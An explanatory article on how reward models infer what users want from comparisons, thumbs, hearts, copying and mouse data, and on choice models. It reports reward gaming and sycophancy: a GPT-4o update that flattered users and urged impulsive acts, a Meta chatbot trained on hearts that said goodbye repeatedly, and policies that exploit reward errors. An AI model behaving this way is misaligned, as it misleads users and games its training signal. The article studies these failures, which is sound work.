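# How reward and preference models infer what users want from ambiguous behaviour

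## What a choice can say about a motive

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a large body of documents. It can then continue almost any passage, but often not in the way a person asking for help would want. To narrow this gap, developers show people alternative replies and record which one they choose. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score meant to track how much people would want it. They then adjust the language model until its replies score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

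Most reward models start out as preference models, trained to predict which of two replies a person will choose. The choices come from labellers, who are paid or asked to compare replies and are usually not the finished system's users. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which contains two replies to one prompt and a record of which one the labeller chose, but seldom the reason.

Suppose a user has asked for an opinion on a business plan, and a labeller compares two replies. Reply A is longer than reply B, more accurate, and more flattering about the plan. The labeller picks A. They may have chosen it for its accuracy, or they may have known too little about the business to judge accuracy and instead liked the praise or took length as a sign of effort. The recorded choice would be the same in each case. A reward model trained on it will still credit some feature of A, and it matters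 which one because the language model will then learn to produce more of it.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern for later work. About 40 contractors produced the human data. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine replies, so a ranking of nine yielded 36 preference pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Labellers also noted whether a reply made things up, failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The reward model's training formula uses only a prompt, a winning reply and a losing reply, so it leaves out those notes.

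The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how scores turn into choices. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two replies with equal scores each have an even chance. A lead of one point gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training lowers a loss, a penalty for poor predictions, averaged over all the pairs:

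loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model, adding a small layer that outputs a single number, and training the whole model to reduce a loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points above the rejected one, 0.69 when they score the same, and 2.13 when the chosen reply scores two points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this training amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

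*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from an older theory of choice in economics and psychology. In that theory, a person perceives the reward of each option plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The theory explains choices only by reward and chance, with no separate term for a steady habit, such as preferring whichever reply looks more thorough. Because such a habit recurs from pair to pair, a flexible enough model will fit it as reward.

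Developers use the finished reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The reward model scores the policy's replies, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy trained only to raise the score tends to exploit the score's errors. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the same preference pairs.

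Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, but no such check exists for an opinion on a business plan. The Bradley–Terry form is still the dominant form of reward model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). DeepSeek used both preference-based reward models and automatic checks in the final training stage of R1, a reasoning model with a public training recipe.

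### A motive as a slope

Nowhere does a reward model contain a sentence such as "the labeller wanted accuracy". It contains a function from text to a number. To see how such a function can still attribute a motive, take the simplest version, a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × length + w₂ × accuracy + w₃ × flattery.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats a sum of this kind, with the person's true weights, as the ideal that a reward model should approximate. Real reward models are neural networks without labelled terms, but one can still ask how much the score rises when a reply becomes more flattering and nothing else changes. That slope is how much the model rewards flattery, and a motive appears in a reward model only as a slope of this kind.

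Suppose reply A exceeds reply B by one unit each on accuracy, length and flattery, and the labeller chooses A. A reward model with a weight of 2 on accuracy and 0 on the other features gives that choice a probability of 88%. A model with all its weight on flattery gives the same probability, as does one with a weight of two thirds on each feature. The loss is 0.13 in every case, so the choice fits all three models equally well. Their predictions differ for another pair, in which reply C is accurate, short and blunt while reply D is inaccurate, long and flattering. The accuracy model gives C an 88% chance of being chosen, the evenly weighted model 34%, and the flattery model 12%. Policies trained on the three models would drift in different directions.

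*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the training signal. A person judges a reply on many criteria, but the model receives only one bit per comparison, with no breakdown of the reasons, and may learn surface patterns such as length or politeness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives an example from mathematics, where correctness is hard for a model to verify without reasoning, so the score tends to track how detailed the solution looks. The labellers may have cared only about correctness, but detail accompanied it often enough to serve as a proxy.

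Labellers sometimes introduce errors into preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common ones, including that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer fluent answers that are wrong. A model that learns to reward fluency from such data has predicted its labellers well. Labellers may also misjudge what the user who wrote the prompt wanted. The InstructGPT team told labellers to try to infer the user's intention, and acknowledged that their reading could differ from what the user actually meant. A reward model therefore learns from one person's guess about what another person wanted. InstructGPT's trained labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

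### Predicting a choice and inferring what lay behind it

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) call a task an inversion problem when its goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not directly measure. They illustrate this with a fictional "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It keeps milk in stock and finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, previously kept in check by a private rule of buying only a few small bags. Because Doritos get eaten whenever they are in the house, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

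The manufacturer's only aim is a pantry that people enjoy over the long run, so greed doesn't explain the failure. The mistake is to infer that people want whatever they will eat. Three of the same researchers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, had made this point earlier with a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models an online platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which can still make them worse off because it takes what they do as evidence of what they want.

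More data of the same kind will not close the gap between what people do and what they want. *The Inversion Problem* compares behavioural data to sonar. Sonar records how long a sound takes to return, but converting that time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Likewise, inferring wants from behaviour requires a theory of how wants turn into actions. Another thousand evenings of empty Doritos bags would help the pantry predict what its owner will eat, but would not reveal that the owner regrets eating it.

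The snack example fits labellers less well, because comparing two replies invites deliberation in a way that clicking and scrolling do not. The paper's radiologist example is closer. Developers who want to automate the reading of X-rays typically train models on radiologists' past diagnoses, and studies suggest that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, when they are tired. A model trained on these diagnoses learns from the tired ones along with the rest. Labellers, too, are paid for judgements that stand in for something better than any single judgement. The paper also suggests that inversion problems may be more common than pure prediction problems, but it bases this on how easily its authors could think of examples, so it doesn't show how badly any particular reward model is affected.

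*From Weights to Words* (2026) connects this problem directly to RLHF. Two alternatives can differ on thousands of features at once, so many different reasons could explain a single choice between them. People narrow these down using what they know about other people. Told that a student chose Brown University over Penn State, they think of small classes and the liberal arts, not of Brown coming first in the alphabet. A model given only the choice lacks this knowledge, so it has no grounds for ruling out alphabetical order.

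Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues think inversion can be useful without being perfect. A pantry would already be better if it simply restocked the fruit but, for the Doritos, gave each of several possible motives a probability and revised those probabilities as evidence arrived. The rules for doing this are well understood.

### Explaining away

A homeowner with a new automatic sprinkler finds the grass wet in the morning and concludes that the sprinkler ran. Then the newspaper reports overnight rain, and the homeowner becomes less confident that it did. The rain explains the wet grass, which was the only evidence that the sprinkler had run, even though the rain had no effect on the sprinkler itself.

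Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, open their review of the psychology of such reasoning with this case. The psychologist Harold Kelley had stated the rule in the early 1970s as the discounting principle, which DiVitto and McArthur (1978) quote. It holds that people give a cause less credit for an effect when other plausible causes are also present. Artificial intelligence researchers call the pattern explaining away, which means lowering one's belief in one cause of an event after learning that another cause, sufficient to produce the event, was present. Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish the two terms. They use explaining away when belief in the first cause returns to its level before the event, and discounting when it falls below that level.

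The labeller's choice of reply A can be worked through in the same way. Leave length aside and consider two motives, wanting accuracy and wanting flattery. Suppose that each is present with probability 0.5, that neither makes the other more likely, that either is enough to make the labeller pick A, and that a labeller with neither motive picks B. There are four possible labellers:

| Wants accuracy | Wants flattery | Probability before the choice | Picks A | Probability after A is picked |
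|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.25 | yes | 0.33 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | yes | 0.33 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | yes | 0.33 |
| no | no | 0.25 | no | 0 |

The choice eliminates the last row and leaves the other three equally likely. The accuracy motive is present in two of the three, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the same is true of the flattery motive. If we then learn that the labeller did want flattery, only the first and third rows remain. The probability of the accuracy motive falls back to 0.5, its value before the choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about accuracy. If we instead learn that the labeller did not want flattery, only the second row remains, and the accuracy motive is certain.

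Real motives are seldom sufficient on their own, so the correction is smaller. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each motive adds two points to A's lead, and labellers with neither motive choose at random. Picking A then raises the probability of the accuracy motive from 0.5 to 0.57. Learning that flattery was present lowers it to 0.53, and learning that flattery was absent raises it to 0.64. These shifts go in the same direction however many points each motive adds. Under this formula, each additional motive raises the chance of the choice by a smaller proportion than it would have done alone. So if the motives are independent and their effects on the score add up, learning that a second motive was present always makes the first less probable, given the choice. Most reward models assume this formula, which implies that explaining away is the right way to reason about the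 labeller.

Learning that flattery was present does not always make accuracy a less likely motive. Wellman and Henrion (1993) showed in *Explaining 'explaining away'* that confirming one cause can also increase belief in another, depending on how the two interact. This happens if accuracy and flattery are independent motives, each present half the time, and a labeller picks A nine times in ten when both are present and one time in ten otherwise. After the labeller picks A, the probability that accuracy was a motive is 0.83, and learning that flattery was present raises it to 0.90. How much belief in accuracy should change also depends on how common each motive was beforehand, whether the motives tend to occur together, and how many others might have been at work. A model that ignored these factors and cut its credit for accuracy whenever flattery was present would also make mistakes.

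The central question is whether trained reward and preference models give a motive less credit when another explanation already accounts for the choice. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, and more recent experiments test language models that reason in words. An ordinary reward model, however, has a single scoring function fitted to many people's choices, with no set of possible labellers to update. Any correction must therefore appear in how much the score rises with each feature. A choice that flattery already explains should add little to the credit for accuracy, while the choice of an accurate reply that flatters nobody should add a good deal. The Bradley–Terry loss has no separate term for this correction, which can come only from the choices in the data and from how training divides credit among the features that go with them.

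## Choosing which behaviour to learn from

A reward model can learn to give flattery less credit only from data in which the flattering replies are not always the accurate ones. Much therefore depends on which behaviour a developer records. Paid comparisons are the standard choice, and they let the developer control which two replies a labeller sees. But labellers cost money and can only guess what users want.

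The alternative is to learn from what people do as they use the product, such as pressing thumbs-up, copying a reply, carrying on talking, or leaving. Behaviour that doesn't directly compare replies is called implicit feedback, though some researchers count a thumbs-up as explicit and keep the term for acts such as copying. Implicit feedback is cheap to collect and comes from the people whose wants matter. But the user has usually seen only one reply, and each act can be explained in more than one way.

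| Behaviour | Obvious reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of two replies for pay | This reply is better | It looks more thorough; the labeller guessed, or misread what the user wanted |
| Giving a thumbs-up or heart | The user liked this reply | The conversation was ending politely; an earlier reply had solved the problem; the reply agreed with the user |
| Copying a reply | It was useful | The user wanted to correct it or show someone a mistake |
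| Not copying it | It was useless | The user read it and needed nothing more; people seldom copy replies of this kind |
| Continuing | The reply was engaging | It failed, and the user is asking again |
| Leaving | The reply was poor | It answered the question; something interrupted the user |
| Lingering with mouse or eyes | The user was interested | The reply was long, or hard to follow |

Companies that recommend videos and posts have relied on implicit feedback for much longer, and some of their users now act with the algorithm in mind. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Interviewees often clicked on a post or quickly skipped it to change what the platform would show them next. The paper opens with a student who skips videos she would normally enjoy because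 her feed has become repetitive. A model that treated each skip as dislike would get her tastes wrong. Interviews can show that people do this but not how often, and chatbot users may have less reason to do it.

*MTRec* (2025) points out that people also skip videos they have already seen elsewhere, and click on headlines but then dislike the article. It proposes inferring a person's hidden satisfaction from what they do next, assuming that people act to maximise their satisfaction over time. On a short-video platform, the method raised average viewing time by 7%, but viewers may have watched more without being more satisfied.

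### Thumbs and hearts

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how a GPT‑4o update made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings had probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's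 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal, because a reply that earns a thumbs-up by agreeing with the user will score well both in training and in a test that counts thumbs. OpenAI tried candidate models on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response.

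Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account cannot show how much the thumbs data contributed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Meta that varied only the weight given to one kind of user feedback. The team first trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

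| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In many of those cases, users gave the heart because the conversation was ending, but the reward model credited the farewell. It took up to ten earlier turns as input, so it had some evidence that a conversation was ending, but no record of whether the user had meant to leave.

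The heart model also penalised valid refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing their requests. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### Good predictors that made poor targets

Before the trial, the heart model had looked very accurate. Han and colleagues averaged its scores for each of ten chatbot versions over the same 10,000 prompts, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users gave.

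*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Meta, reports a similar pattern with thumbs-ups and continued conversations. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward came from Bradley–Terry preference models trained on annotators' comparisons. They also trained models on live behaviour to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, both behaviour models tracked the preference model closely, with similar win rates between chatbot versions and scores that rose from version 7 to version 12. But the team judged the behaviour models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because of four biases.

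Thumbs ratings often come late. Users tend to leave an early clarifying question unrated and rate the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained on these ratings scores a long answer above the clarifying question that made a good answer possible. Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, when users are saying thank you or good night, and a model trained on them learns to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the ChatGPT episode.

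The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings differs by type of task, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict ratings fairly well by recognising the task, without judging the reply. Comparisons by paid raters avoid this problem because both replies answer the same prompt, so knowing the task does not help predict which one the rater prefers.

The fourth bias is carry-over from earlier turns. The models gave too much weight to earlier signs that the user was satisfied, and too little to the latest reply. Earlier turns can also affect the policy independently of the reward model. When the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. This happened because language models imitate the style of the conversation so far. A developer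 who saw only the extra emojis might have blamed the reward model.

The direction of a bias depends on what the developer counts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains a coding model on live behaviour, such as whether users keep its edits. In a live test, users kept edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. At one point the reward penalised bad edits but not questions, so the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less until the team changed the reward. Cursor's reward overvalued clarifying questions, whereas Meta's thumbs models undervalued them, and neither signal recorded whether the user's request had been unclear.

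A model can rank finished systems well and still fail as a target, probably because training changes behaviour that the finished systems had in common. Nobody had trained Han and colleagues' ten versions to earn hearts, so the versions may have differed in quality while saying goodbye about equally often. Suppose a heart model's score is a weighted sum of a reply's quality and its friendliness as a farewell. If every version says goodbye equally often, the score ranks them correctly by quality, however much weight it gives to farewells. A policy trained against the score can raise it through either part, and adding a farewell is easier than improving an answer.

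Annotators' comparisons are also vulnerable to this. The preference model favoured version 12 of the character model over its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In the live test, users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. They used the thumbs and continuation models only as extra scores when selecting sample replies for fine-tuning. They describe the four biases but do not measure them, so the heart trial is better evidence of how much damage a direct target of this kind can do.

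### Correcting for people who do not act

Users can rate a reply thumbs up or thumbs down, but a record of copying shows only which replies they copied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe two difficulties with such data. First, the data contain no certain negatives, because a user may like a reply without copying it. Second, some replies are more likely to prompt a response than others. People often copy a factual answer they like, but they rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A model that counted every uncopied reply as a failure would therefore learn to give casual conversation low scores.

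The ImplicitRM method treats each case as the result of two hidden facts: whether the user liked the reply, and whether the user was inclined to act. Together these give four groups, and the user copies the reply only when both are true. The last two columns below show an invented example in which users like 60% of replies in both settings, but are inclined to act on 80% of factual answers and only 10% of chat replies.

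| Liked the reply | Disposed to act | Copies it | Factual answer | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| no | yes | no | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| yes | no | no | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| no | no | no | 0.08 | 0.36 |

If the user does not copy the reply, only the last three rows remain. The probability that the user liked the reply then falls from 0.60 to 0.12/0.52, or 0.23, for the factual answer, but only to 0.54/0.94, or 0.57, for the chat reply. This is an example of explaining away. People rarely copy chat replies even when they like them, so the missing copy is only weak evidence about whether the user liked this one.

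During training, one small network estimates p, the probability that the user liked the reply, and another estimates t, the probability that the user was disposed to act. The method uses them to calculate how likely it is that the user liked an uncopied reply:

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

For a copied reply, w is 1. The first network then learns from the loss

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p),

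so the uncopied chat reply in the example counts as 57% liked and 43% disliked. A matching loss trains the second network, and the cycle repeats with the new estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would use if they knew exactly what each user liked. This condition is hard to meet because the data show only how often people copy, which is p × t. A copy rate of 30% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.5 as well as p = 0.5 and t = 0.6, so separating liking from readiness to act requires information besides the copies. The derivation also assumes that the two are independent for a given prompt and reply, although a delighted user may be more ready to act than a satisfied one.

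The experiments used known ratings from three public datasets to simulate which replies users would copy, and measured R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model accounts for. Compared with treating every uncopied reply as disliked, ImplicitRM raised R² from 0.12 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.15 to 0.52 on UltraFeedback and from 0.55 to 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best existing methods reached 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. Removing either part of the correction lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.68 without the allowance for users liking replies they didn't copy, and to 0.65 without the estimate of how readiness to act varied. A policy trained with the corrected reward model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of how safely a model responds to harmful requests, compared with 0.84 with the uncorrected one.

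These experiments simulated copying instead of recording it from real users. The simulated chance of acting depended on whether a reply was good, not on the kind of request, so the results don't show how well the method would handle the difference that motivates it, between chat and factual answers. The method also treats every copy as a sign that the user liked the reply. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as an exception, and a programmer who copies faulty code into a bug report would be another.

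### Mouse and eye movements

Only 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to an estimate cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The team tested whether reading behaviour could supply the missing feedback. Crowdworkers chose topics, asked language models at least three questions about each, and rated the replies. A website recorded the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking. After removing 24 workers for poor-quality work, the team had data from 59 workers on 1,336 tasks, including 695 in which workers compared two replies side by side.

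Models that used only the text predicted the preferred reply about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% when it also used features such as how long the mouse or eyes stayed on each reply and how far down they went. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. These figures may be too high because the team chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons it later used to test the model. Accuracy was 61% when the model used every feature.

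Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the models' replies from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, while training on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but cut the gain to 0.19, so, as with hearts, the best predictor of people's behaviour was not the best signal to train on.

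A mouse pointer may rest on a reply for reasons other than preference. Long replies overflowed their text boxes, so workers had to put the mouse there to scroll. The mouse followed the eyes closely only for medium and long replies. Workers also read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one, and while some read steadily to the end, others jumped back or barely read at all. The random forest could allow for some of this because it also received the length of each reply. But it needs the reading behaviour as an input, so it cannot score a new reply until somebody has read it.

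### What to record beside each behaviour

Paid comparisons are the strongest candidate for the main training target, because developers can choose pairs that help distinguish between possible reasons for a preference. Nie and colleagues filtered their pairs by differences in length and emoji count for this reason. They also had three annotators judge the same pairs. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59% to 60% when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label. Requiring agreement helps remove noise from the test, but it doesn't remove a bias that all three annotators share, such as mistaking length for effort. Developers still need to record the length, tone and formatting of both replies, and whether the annotator knew enough to judge the content.

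Thumbs and hearts come directly from users, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. To interpret these ratings, a developer needs to know the type of task, how far the conversation had gone, how satisfied the user already was, and whether the reply agreed with the user. It also helps to check the result against evidence other than these ratings.

Users copy a reply for their own purposes, so politeness is less likely to explain it. The main alternative explanation is that they habitually copy some kinds of text and not others. The developer has to estimate the effect of this habit separately, ideally with some record of what the user did with the copied text. Developers can observe whether the user continues or leaves in every conversation, but this reveals the least on its own, because people leave both when a reply has solved their problem and when they have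 given up. The user's next message, or a later return to the same question, can help distinguish the two. Mouse movements provide evidence about people who never rate or copy anything, but they are useful only alongside the length of the reply, the screen layout and the person's usual way of reading. Collecting them also raises a question of consent that a thumbs-up does not.

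## Choosing a model of how people choose

The smart pantry that kept ordering Doritos failed because its design relied on the assumption that people want whatever they will eat. Inferring what people want from their behaviour always requires some assumption of this kind about how wants lead to actions. Researchers call it a choice model.

The most common choice model treats people as roughly rational. They usually pick the option with the highest reward, but sometimes slip. If r(c) is the reward of option c, then

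P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′).

This rule is called noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, choice. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β = 0, every option is equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the noisily rational rule by imagining a person who settles for an option that falls, on average, within some margin of the best one. If nothing else about the person is known, the rule is the description of their choices that assumes the least, and a wider margin gives a lower β. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, the rule has no separate term for a steady habit or a false belief.

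### Every act as a pick from a set of options

Jeon and colleagues extend the rule to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. They treat every act as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen, and translate each option into an outcome that a reward function can score. They call this reward-rational choice. Their examples come from robotics.

| Behaviour | Assumed options | Outcomes compared |
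|---|---|---|
| Comparing two paths | The two paths on show | One path against the other |
| Demonstrating a task | Every path the person could have shown | The demonstrated path against all the rest |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button or do nothing | Stopping there against finishing the path |
| Rewarding or punishing | +1 or −1 | What the robot did against what the person expected |
| Leaving shoes lined up at the door | Every state the room could be in | Past actions that line up shoes against past actions that don't |

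A robot learns little from a person pressing its off button unless it considers that the person could have left the button alone. It can then treat the press as an ordinary comparison and learn that its planned path had a low reward. The row on rewarding and punishing suggests that users may decide whether to give a thumbs-up by comparing a reply with what they expected. If so, a user who is used to poor answers will approve of a mediocre one.

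Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options is unseen, the developer may get it wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study the effects of this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shop sells an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and a cheap, dull one that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

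Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the error. Suppose the shopper is equally likely to want flashy packaging or more peanuts for less money, and the packet that fits their motive scores two points higher than the other, with β = 1. If they compared both packets, buying the flashy one raises the probability of the packaging motive from 0.50 to 0.88. If they saw only the flashy one, they would have bought it whatever their motive, so the probability should stay at 0.50. A robot that considers it equally likely that the shopper saw one packet or compared both arrives at 0.63. This is another case of explaining away, because the shopper may have bought the flashy packet only because they overlooked the other. The same problem arises when a labeller reads only the first paragraph of each reply but the reward model learns from the complete replies.

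Freedman and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned from demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. They drew the person's real options and the robot's assumed options at random. In every class of error, the median reward loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs seldom shifted enough to change its behaviour. They also proved that some errors cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one.

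Errors that follow a human habit can do more damage. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because the person's route ran through lava, the robot inferred that they had chosen it over the lava-free route, and it badly misjudged the rewards. It lost 0.67 points in a game where the goal was worth 2. In the most extreme cases, the person's choice looked like the worst available option under their true reward, and the robot learned close to the opposite of what they wanted.

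### Wants and irrationality

Even with the right set of options, the noisily rational rule leaves an ambiguity. With two options, the chance of choosing A depends only on β multiplied by the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), so people with different reward gaps and different values of β behave identically if the product is the same.

| Reward gap | β | Chance of choosing A | Description of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
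| 1 | 2 | 88% | Slightly prefers A and chooses carefully |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | Strongly prefers A and chooses less carefully |
| −1 | −2 | 88% | Prefers B and tends to pick what they want less |

The first two people rank A above B, so a developer can fix β at 1 by convention and still get the ranking right. The third person ranks B above A. No further comparisons can rule this person out, because reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves all predictions unchanged.

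Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour does not rule out explanations that seem absurd, such as that a person reliably picks what they don't want. They split an explanation into a reward, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Their first result is that for any reward and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. Observation alone therefore can't show which pair of reward and planner is correct, even if it covers everything the person would do in every situation.

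The second result concerns simplicity, measured roughly by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. A program that reproduces a labeller's choices needs only a few extra lines to become an explanation in which the labeller is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they chose, slips included. A few different lines give a labeller who wants nothing and acts from habit. Reversing the signs in the true explanation gives a labeller who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The true explanation also has to reproduce the choices, so it cannot be much shorter than these. It may well be longer, because it has to describe both the labeller's real wants and human biases. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no reason to select it.

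The theorem concerns what behaviour and simplicity can establish by themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Requiring β to be positive is a very weak assumption, and it rules out the third person in the table. Treating a choice as a mistake if the person later regrets it is a stronger one. Behaviour can't confirm such assumptions, but people rely on them whenever they work out what someone else wants, so a developer could use the ones people already share.

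An ordinary reward model rests on a normative assumption too, because it can treat any regular pattern in labellers' choices as something they want.

### False beliefs and weak will

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a choice model that allows for false beliefs and temptation, and compared the preferences it inferred with those that people inferred. In their scenarios, a character walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch, with options that include a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The character may, for example, think that a closed shop is open.

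The model represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is worth about $3.44 today and the $100 about $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

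Alice sets out for a café by the shortest route, not foreseeing that her preference will reverse when she nears a doughnut shop on the way, and she goes into the shop. Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. From Alice's walk, the model infers that she either acts very erratically or gave in to temptation. If she gave in, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop.

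In the most informative test, the character ate doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The model put the probability that the character preferred the café at 0.59. A version without temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought the character preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split and is weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the café. But it suggests that many of them don't infer preferences simply by counting which option the character chose more often.

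People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. In one experiment, 120 participants learned that the character knew the area and had twice gone straight to the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the next walk. In another, 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned tastes or false beliefs, such as the character not knowing about a closer doughnut shop. The model's three leading explanations matched theirs.

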